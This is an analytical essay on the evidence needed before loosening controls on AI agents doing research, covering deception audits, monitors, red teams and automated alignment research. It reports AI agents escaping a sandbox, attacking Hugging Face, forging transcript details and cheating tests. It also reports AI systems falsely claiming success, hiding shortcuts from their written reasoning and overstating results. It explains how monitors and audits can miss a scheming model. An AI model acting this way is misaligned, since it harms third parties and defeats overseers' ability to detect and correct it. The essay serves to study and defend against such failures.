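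According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic cited such pre-release audits in its pilot report on sabotage risk as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. In the Opus 4.6 audit, though, examining internals mostly helped researchers explain odd behaviour they had already noticed. That is useful after an incident, but a company that wants to lift a control needs to find any hidden objectives that have not yet affected behaviour.

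Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, describes a similar change of priorities at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says this work has become urgent because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Two leading teams now give less priority to the full understanding of a model that might show it has no hidden objective.

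### Finding deception and ruling it out

The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour more easily than its internal computations. In a 2025 essay, Amodei suggested that developers who could look inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks interpretability's supporters clearly see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep flaws in their own tools. Finding no deception also doesn't show that there is none, because an auditor who understands 99% of a model may have missed the part that matters.

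A commenter on Nanda's essay suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest. If that part could do AI research, nobody would need to trust the remainder. Another commenter replies that each explanation so far covers only a tiny part of a model, and that none accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of that part.

Another commenter sets a lower bar, arguing that auditors need only learn whether deception is common and rising from one model to the next, or rare and falling. This would suit a decision about automated AI research, which also concerns a series of models. However, if later models were better at hiding deception, auditors would find less of it even if it were becoming more common.

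Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal" alongside other checks. Its value depends on whether an audit catches models that the other checks miss. In the invented example from the discussion of behavioural tests, a model has a 10% chance of scheming, which falls to about 4.5% if it passes the test. Suppose an internal audit catches half of all schemers and wrongly flags 5% of models that aren't scheming. If its misses are independent of the test's, a model that passes both has a 2.4% chance of scheming. With a risk limit of 1% a year, the company could then accept safeguards with a 42% chance of failing against a schemer, up from 22%. But if the audit catches only schemers that the test would have caught anyway, passing it provides no further reassurance.

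Unlike a behavioural test, reading a model's activations does not depend on the model choosing to misbehave. But activations exist only for inputs that someone runs, so an audit of ordinary conversations may find no trace of an objective that becomes active only during the training of a successor. The method that turns activations into text also relies on copies of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the copies' training gives them an incentive to describe an activation fully even if the original model would lie. They also acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

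### What an audit would have to achieve

To bring the chance of scheming below 1% in the same example, the audit would have to catch about 80% of the schemers that had passed the behavioural test. The company would then meet its limit even if its other safeguards always failed against a schemer. To show with 95% confidence that an audit is this good, researchers would need it to catch 14 such schemers in a row.

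Those 14 models should conceal their objectives, pass the company's behavioural tests and come from several kinds of training, because AuditBench's results varied so much with the training method. Three of the four teams in the Marks audit succeeded, which is close to 80%, but all four examined the same model. AuditBench tested many models, and its agent succeeded less than a quarter of the time on the hardest ones. A skilled person with a better agent should do better, but AuditBench did not test that combination.

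The auditors should choose their tools, layers and pass mark before they see the model, and they should examine it doing the work that the control restricts. This will take a lot of compute. The text method writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a single layer throughout a 10,000-token transcript would produce around five million tokens. Its inventors consider the method impractical for much longer transcripts, and an agent's research run can easily be longer. Auditors would probably have to use probes that need little compute to choose which passages to read closely, and then show that the probes don't miss important ones.

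The result must also persuade people outside the company. A commenter on Nanda's essay who works on AI control doubts that evidence from internals alone would convince others that a model is deceptive. Convincing them that a model is not deceptive should be even harder. Outside assessors would need at least access to the model's activations and the right to repeat the audit. The company would therefore have to keep the model available, which OpenAI did not do for the investigators of the July attack.

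## Can oversight of automated research be shown to hold?

An AI company could admit that it doesn't know whether its research model is trustworthy and still ask for looser controls. It would argue that people or other AI systems would catch any harmful action in the research process before it did lasting damage. This argument from AI control relies on evidence about the company's safeguards, so nobody has to find out what the model's objectives are.

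Four steps have to succeed for a company to stop or undo a harmful action. A monitor has to cover that part of the work, the monitor has to flag the action, a reviewer has to recognise the harm, and someone has to stop or undo it in time. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded. The company then stops or undoes 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of harmful actions. A high detection rate for the monitor alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole system works.

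### What oversight has to cover

AI systems inside a company may be able to call other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that "no single checkpoint" can capture the combined risk. Oversight of automated research has to cover at least six things, and the time available to catch a problem differs for each.

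| Part of the process | Example of harm | When someone must catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | A safety monitor that no longer works | Before the code goes into use |
| Training runs | A run that nobody authorised | Before anyone uses the resulting model |
| Training data | Examples that give the successor dangerous goals | Before the successor starts work |
| Computing use | Chips doing work that nobody approved | While the job is running |
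| Evaluation results | A falsified safety score | Before anyone makes a decision based on it |
| Communication between agents | Coordination between agents meant to work separately | Before the agents act on it |

A gap in one row of the table can make the others unreliable. If an agent can change the code that records computing use, for example, the company can't trust the records. Clymer and colleagues propose four minimum safeguards, but the one on detection mainly requires tools to catch misuse of computing power, which is only one row. Labels and grades need checking too, since models now produce many of them. Lynch and colleagues document recent failures in frontier models, including mislabelling.

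### Nine real alarms among a thousand false ones

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day reviewers receive nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the alarms are false.

At ten minutes per alarm, the reviewers need about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off. A large AI company could afford that. It would be harder to keep the reviewers attentive when dismissing an alarm is nearly always the right decision. If they recognise 80% of the real alarms, the company stops only about seven of the ten harmful actions. If they also wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they will accuse agents of about ten harmful actions a day that never happened. Ten minutes may also be far too little time to find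 a subtle flaw in training code.

A second, slower monitor could filter the alarms before people see them. If it passed on 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, people would receive about eight real alarms and ten false ones a day, few enough to investigate properly. But the two monitors together would miss about two harmful actions a day instead of one. Filtering also depends on the monitors making different mistakes, because a second monitor that flagged the same harmless actions would pass on most of the false alarms.

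How much a missed action matters depends on how many actions sabotage takes. Suppose the company withdraws a model as soon as it confirms one act of sabotage. If sabotage takes five separate actions and the first monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each, all five get past it once in 100,000 attempts. They are much more likely to get past it if they all rely on the same blind spot. If sabotage takes only one action, each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of scheming, one such attempt would use up the year's allowance for failed safeguards.

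Oversight is therefore much better at stopping long campaigns than single irreversible acts. A company relying on it should make sure no agent can do lasting damage with one action, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change to a successor's training before it takes effect.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports on OpenAI research published in 2025, in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on coding tests, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. If those rates held in the example above, reading the reasoning would reduce missed actions from four a day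 to one every two days.

However, a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naru News reports that when the model changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time on average.

Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. But solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts by the end of training, and the share of shortcuts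 the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty in the first run probably made the model stop mentioning them. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the penalty in the first run was an accident, so a policy against such penalties is not enough. A company that relies on these monitors should also check that no part of training has rewarded the model for innocent-looking reasoning.

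Even without such a penalty, some models can control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. Losing reasoning as evidence would matter most when a harmful action looks ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

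### What OpenAI missed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack shows how oversight worked in a real research environment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on an improvised message board went on to take part in the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

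OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant this was |
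| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

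The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but the scale of the attack emerged later. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved.

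The 27 June alert is the most troubling part of this record. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents using a message board, but the test continued. The company needed a rule about when to stop and someone clearly responsible for applying it, because a better detector would not have changed the decision to continue.

OpenAI also already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising the behaviour in this incident, so the claim is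 weak evidence that they would catch a different kind.

The agents also acted without safeguards that OpenAI includes in its commercial products. In tests after the incident, adding those products' instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Kwon and Casper write that companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more access than the systems they sell. A company's safety record with customers is therefore poor evidence about the safety of its research environment.

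Investigators could not fully trust the records either. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found small forgeries in transcripts from OpenAI. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different logs, but a company that offers such logs as evidence has to show that its agents cannot alter them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents reading the transcripts missed data and made things up, and one played down a deceptive act because other agents had approved it. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

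### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the rule covers any use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which addresses the failure of 27 June more directly.

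Thirty minutes may be too long to wait for a pause. On 11 July, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first getting the company's servers to reveal internal settings. OpenAI also aims to send its notifications within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, so a pause could come up to an hour after the flag. It is developing automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which would be faster but would interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor was wrong.

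False alarms limit how widely a company can apply such a rule. If all of the roughly 1,000 daily alarms in the earlier example started a 30-minute clock, about 21 cases would be open at any moment. The company would have to limit the rule to alarms it rated severe, and the rule would then miss harmful actions wrongly rated as minor.

### What surviving a red team supports

A company can gather evidence for AI control before an incident by having a red team of people or AI models play the part of a model trying to sabotage its research. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model misbehaves, but a red team tries as hard as it can to do so, so the result doesn't depend on whether the research model has a hidden objective or recognises a test.

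A successful attack by the red team shows that the safeguards have a flaw, while a failed one gives the company some evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge of the safeguards. About 300 independent attempts without a success would put an upper bound of 1% on such a team's success rate. The bound applies to the research model only if the model is no better than the team at defeating the safeguards. A more capable model might succeed often, perhaps by a method the team never considered.

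In July, agents at OpenAI got out of an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated, by combining flaws that nobody had known about. An assessor who had accepted the earlier tests as proof of containment would have been wrong, even if OpenAI had reported them accurately.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also report that a METR employee, David Rein, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. This was useful work, but three weeks is only about 120 working hours, which 1,200 agents working in parallel would accumulate in six minutes. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of Rein's. Still, a company that treats a red team's failure to break its controls as evidence that they hold would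 have to show that the red team's greater skill made up for the agents' greater numbers.

A company could use the research model itself to red-team the safeguards, so that the red team is exactly as capable as the model being overseen. A scheming model, however, might hold back and report that the safeguards were sound. The company could test for this by planting weaknesses of known difficulty and checking whether the model reported them, but a model that recognised the planted ones could report only those. Using a different model avoids this problem, but the company then has to show that the substitute is at least as capable.

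The tests also have to include the people who respond to alarms, since their decisions failed on 27 June. A company could insert harmless imitations of sabotage into real work without warning the reviewers, and count how many they stopped in time. As with audits, 29 successes in a row would support a success rate of at least 90% for the whole system against sabotage like the imitations. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its safeguards work. Regular checks matter because a successful test may be weak evidence about the system a few months later. OpenAI notes in its technical report that several small and apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

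### What companies disclose about their monitoring

An assessor needs to know how much of the research process a company monitors. In its account of the incident, OpenAI is frank about the evaluations it left out but vague about quantities. It says that before July it monitored the reasoning in "many" of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. It calls its monitors "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident, a description that gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. According to the technical report, the company is still working towards monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools.

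Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on monitoring for AI control. It also finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". Involvement is a weak standard, because a person who only sets an agent's task and reads its summary is involved even if nobody has looked at the code.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies make more specific disclosures, including what proportion of changes to their training pipelines human experts review, how those reviews are done, how long agents work without human direction, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors. Some of these details could help competitors, or help a misaligned model evade the safeguards. They therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders,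 who could include embedded evaluators.

The law currently requires less. Kwon and Casper's review of rules as of January 2026 found that California and New York require companies to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries about internal use. Neither state requires companies to submit the underlying test data or has a way to verify the summaries independently.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies. Such a log would be valuable, but assessors could interpret its totals only if they knew how much of the agents' work each company monitored. A company that monitored half of its agents' work might record half as many incidents as an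 equally risky company that monitored all of it, and so appear safer.

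## Can AI systems supply the safety evidence themselves?

Behavioural tests, interpretability audits and red-teaming all need skilled people, who are scarce and much slower than AI agents. If AI can speed up capabilities research, perhaps it can speed up safety research too, so that safeguards keep pace with the models. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them to handle more capable AI safely. Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios in which the first loop runs at machine speed while safety research is still limited by the speed of human work.

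If AI agents could do safety research ten times as fast as people, the year or so that the AI Futures Project expects from domestic controls would be enough for ten years of human work. But the same agents would also speed up capabilities research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* asks how much extra work it takes to keep each new level of capability safe, compared with the work of reaching that level. The extra work could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as models improve, or it could be ten times the work of reaching that level. In the second case, a company that split its agents evenly between safety and capabilities would fall further behind on safety with every model.

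Speed also helps only if someone can tell whether the research is right.

### Why safety research is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but disastrously wrong evidence of safety without any of them trying to. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and three of them also worked on the debate-based safety case. They examine a plan in which one generation of agents, working with people, does alignment research (research on making AI behave as intended) for the next generation. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a single judgement of how likely the new model is to be safe, based on all the evidence. If the result is good enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

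An overall safety assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one expert's opinion. Whatever its form, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the models that such assessments rate at 1% risk should turn out to be unsafe.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail while the company believes it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways it could fail. The first agents could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next model and the company would know that it had failed.

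The paper places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they know. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

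Progress in capabilities research is mostly easy to measure. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers can't do the same, because nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on deliberately flawed models. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the real model, and how the results fit together.

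Even work that looks clear-cut involves many of these judgements. An agent that red-teams a model must choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting to test for them, interpret what the model does and decide how to report it. At an early stage of automation, people still set the research direction and assemble the overall safety assessment. Later, agents invent the metrics and write the assessment, and the human researchers become more like a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

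Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where testing is harder. In alignment research, researchers may not discover that an assessment was mistaken until the model that passed it causes a catastrophe.

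### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

Human safety researchers make mistakes too, so the case against automation depends on AI mistakes being worse or harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this.

Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so it will tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer may not think to look for it.

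Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to share more mistakes than a group of human researchers would. They can also produce far more research than people can read closely, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes hidden connections between results harder to find. An alignment method for a superintelligent system might even depend on concepts that people cannot understand, so they could not find any errors in it however long they had.

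This last reason concerns future systems, while the others could apply to current agents. We already have plenty of evidence that models produce bad work and misreport it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But those errors were fairly easy to catch, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are. They report no experiment comparing how many errors reviewers miss in AI-written and human-written safety research. The prediction that AI errors will be harder to spot is therefore plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

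None of the five reasons requires the agents to have a hidden objective. An agent that sincerely does what its training rewarded could still produce incorrect research that pleases reviewers. So even an audit that proved the research agents were not scheming would not show that their conclusions about the next model were correct.

### Five studies with the same blind spot

An overall safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and that together look overwhelming. But if all ten assume the same false theory of how AI agents behave, they may all fail.

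Suppose assessors initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They run five studies on it. Each study always passes a safe model and passes an unsafe one a quarter of the time. The model passes all five. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model would pass all five with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so the probability that this model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

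Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five studies share a blind spot that lets any unsafe model through. More generally, if *c* is the chance of a shared blind spot and *n* is the number of studies, an unsafe model passes them all with probability

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.25ⁿ,

and the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe is *P*/(1 + *P*). For five studies and a 10% chance of a blind spot, that comes to about 9%, roughly ninety times the figure for independent studies.

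| Studies passed | Risk if independent | Risk with a 1% chance of a shared blind spot | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk. If there is a 10% chance that the studies share a blind spot, a thousand of them would still leave the risk at about 9%. One more study without the blind spot, but otherwise no better than the others, would cut it to about 2.5%. This is a problem for automated safety research, whose main advantage is volume. A company that wants to lift a control would gain more from one study with a different method, model and reviewers than from another thousand by the same agents.

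The result also depends almost entirely on the 10%, which nobody can measure directly. Estimating it is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique. Others involve whole groups of studies and don't show up when an assessor compares them in pairs. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

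Bowkis and colleagues mention several partial remedies. Safety engineers track connections in the evidence with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams showing which uncertainties depend on which others. An agent could pick out the few most important studies, but people would have to trust its choice. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People could check a handful of studies properly, though a blind spot in the original research could carry over into the new ones. Debate does not yet solve the problem, because existing methods have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

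### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can already check a large part of alignment research. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some work, including much capabilities research, only has to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, which includes physics, biology and mathematics, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether a proof is correct. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement there.

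Carlsmith would begin by automating alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Agents could then do a huge amount of work on improving the methods of checking, for example by testing ways to detect scheming or studying when good behaviour carries over to new tasks. Researchers would use the improved methods to automate conceptual work. His aim is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Reaching that aim would not require the company to remove people, who could keep checking the work and step in when they found a problem.

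Commercial pressure should help, because companies will spend heavily to make AI's work easier to judge. Difficulty in judging that work also limits AI's use in capabilities research and other sciences. But Carlsmith warns that solutions from other sciences may arrive too late, and that alignment research may be harder to judge than work in those fields.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much an experiment can settle. An experiment can reliably show that a detection method finds flaws planted in a small model. But a case for lifting a control has to show that the method will work on a larger model whose flaws nobody planted, and the experiment can't show that. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe the real model. Carlsmith's plan therefore leaves some fuzzy judgement,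 but it could make that judgement much easier by giving people better instruments first.

Agents might instead learn good judgement from easier tasks. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hopes it will become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. People would have to be able to judge the new tests to find out whether it had learned anything better, which was the original difficulty.

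### When to defer to AI

At some point people may stop checking the substance of the work. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing AI systems trust from handing them decisions, and notes that either can happen without the other. For example, a board would hand over trust but not decisions if it kept the formal power to lift a control but relied entirely on an AI assessment that none of its members could check.

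This can happen without anyone choosing it. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the paper on minimum safeguards for automated research, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person clicks "approve". That is as much work as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day, so the approval provides very little oversight.

In 2025 Clymer set out two conditions under which replacing human overseers with AI would improve safety. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, including anticipating problems and noticing their own mistakes. A company could test this by working with them for several months. It could also leave the safety research of 2024 out of their training data and see whether they rediscovered it. The agents must be more trustworthy than the people as well, which means that they are about as safe as they appear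 and will stay so until the task is done. Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish and offers four arguments that a company could combine:

- The agents are roughly aligned, they are not faking it, and they will work to keep one another that way.
- Automated safeguards would contain them even if they were misaligned, because several agents would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to escape detection.
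- Agents working under close human supervision have already studied the decision so thoroughly that more supervised research would hardly change the answer.
- The agents have incentives to behave, such as a promised share of the benefits of AI or a reward for exposing one another's misconduct.

Shared blind spots weaken most of these arguments. Copies of one model might all overlook the same drift in their values, or all misbehave together, and Clymer says the agents' faults must not be too closely correlated. The argument from thorough research is particularly vulnerable. If the supervised agents and their reviewers share a false assumption, more research will keep confirming the same answer, and the company may conclude that nothing is left to learn. Clymer thinks the argument from incentives provides less assurance than the others, and he regards automated safeguards as a second layer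 of defence.

His standard is also relative, because deferring to AI only has to be safer than continuing with human oversight. People leak secrets, make mistakes and grow tired of false alarms. If their oversight is bad enough, agents could easily meet the standard and still leave a risk far above 1% a year. Evidence that AI oversees research better than people do is a good reason to change the overseers, but it doesn't show that the research is safe enough to lift the controls.

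Redwood Research focuses on how to test agents before deferring to them. A developer would first rule out whatever could make behavioural tests highly misleading, including scheming, poisoned training data, outsiders hijacking the agents, and agents acting differently because they are obviously being tested. It would then build tests of ability and alignment, including tests of whether good performance extends to work that people cannot check. Finally, it would improve the agents until they did well, taking care not to fit them to the tests.

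Each step depends on the one before it. If the agents are scheming, improving their test scores may achieve nothing. Redwood mostly assumes that scheming has been solved separately, but nobody has solved it yet. Even with scheming solved, Redwood expects the remaining work to be difficult, because the agents need sound judgement on messy, conceptual questions where feedback is poor or absent. It suggests aiming for agents about as good as top human experts and deferring to the least capable models that can do the job, since these are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee.

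Redwood also recommends this approach for a desperate situation, in which a developer must hurry and cannot get more time. It says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks". It would prefer that developers have something like a safety case before they advance capabilities further, but thinks that unlikely. A company that can still keep its controls in place is in a better position than that developer, so an argument that deference is the least bad option would not justify lifting those controls.

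### How good AI research is now

Clymer's requirement that agents outperform people is the easiest part of these proposals to test, and current models do not meet it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked members of the original research teams to grade the results. One paper, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

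The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their own computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. But the experts rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

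The agent on the second project tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its expert reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be especially dangerous in safety research, where an agent could conclude from a few failed searches that a model was not scheming.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments, and they dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. This supports the view that research can mislead without intent to deceive. The experts found the errors without much trouble, so the study doesn't show that such errors are hard to spot. But those experts had spent months on the same questions, and an assessor faced with hundreds of AI-written safety studies would know far less about each one.

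AI reviewers caught many of the same flaws, including a general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the agents' reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

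The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures.

Agents can struggle even when success is measured by a single number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents instead hedged so heavily that readers struggled to see what the agents had found. An assessor therefore can't correct AI reports by discounting their claims by a standard amount.

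Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard for employees. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

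That preference is a problem for any plan in which AI checks AI. If a company's agents write the safety studies and the same model reviews them, the reviewer may favour the work for reasons unrelated to its quality. Its approval would then add little independent evidence.

### What people could accept from AI already

People can check some AI-produced evidence without trusting the agent that found it. If an agent reports a way around a safeguard, or a prompt that makes a model sabotage code, people can try it themselves. Carlsmith argues that automated research could usefully produce evidence of danger even if it never becomes good enough to solve alignment. But such findings mostly give a company reasons to keep a control. If an agent reports that there are no weaknesses, people can't confirm this without knowing how well it searched.

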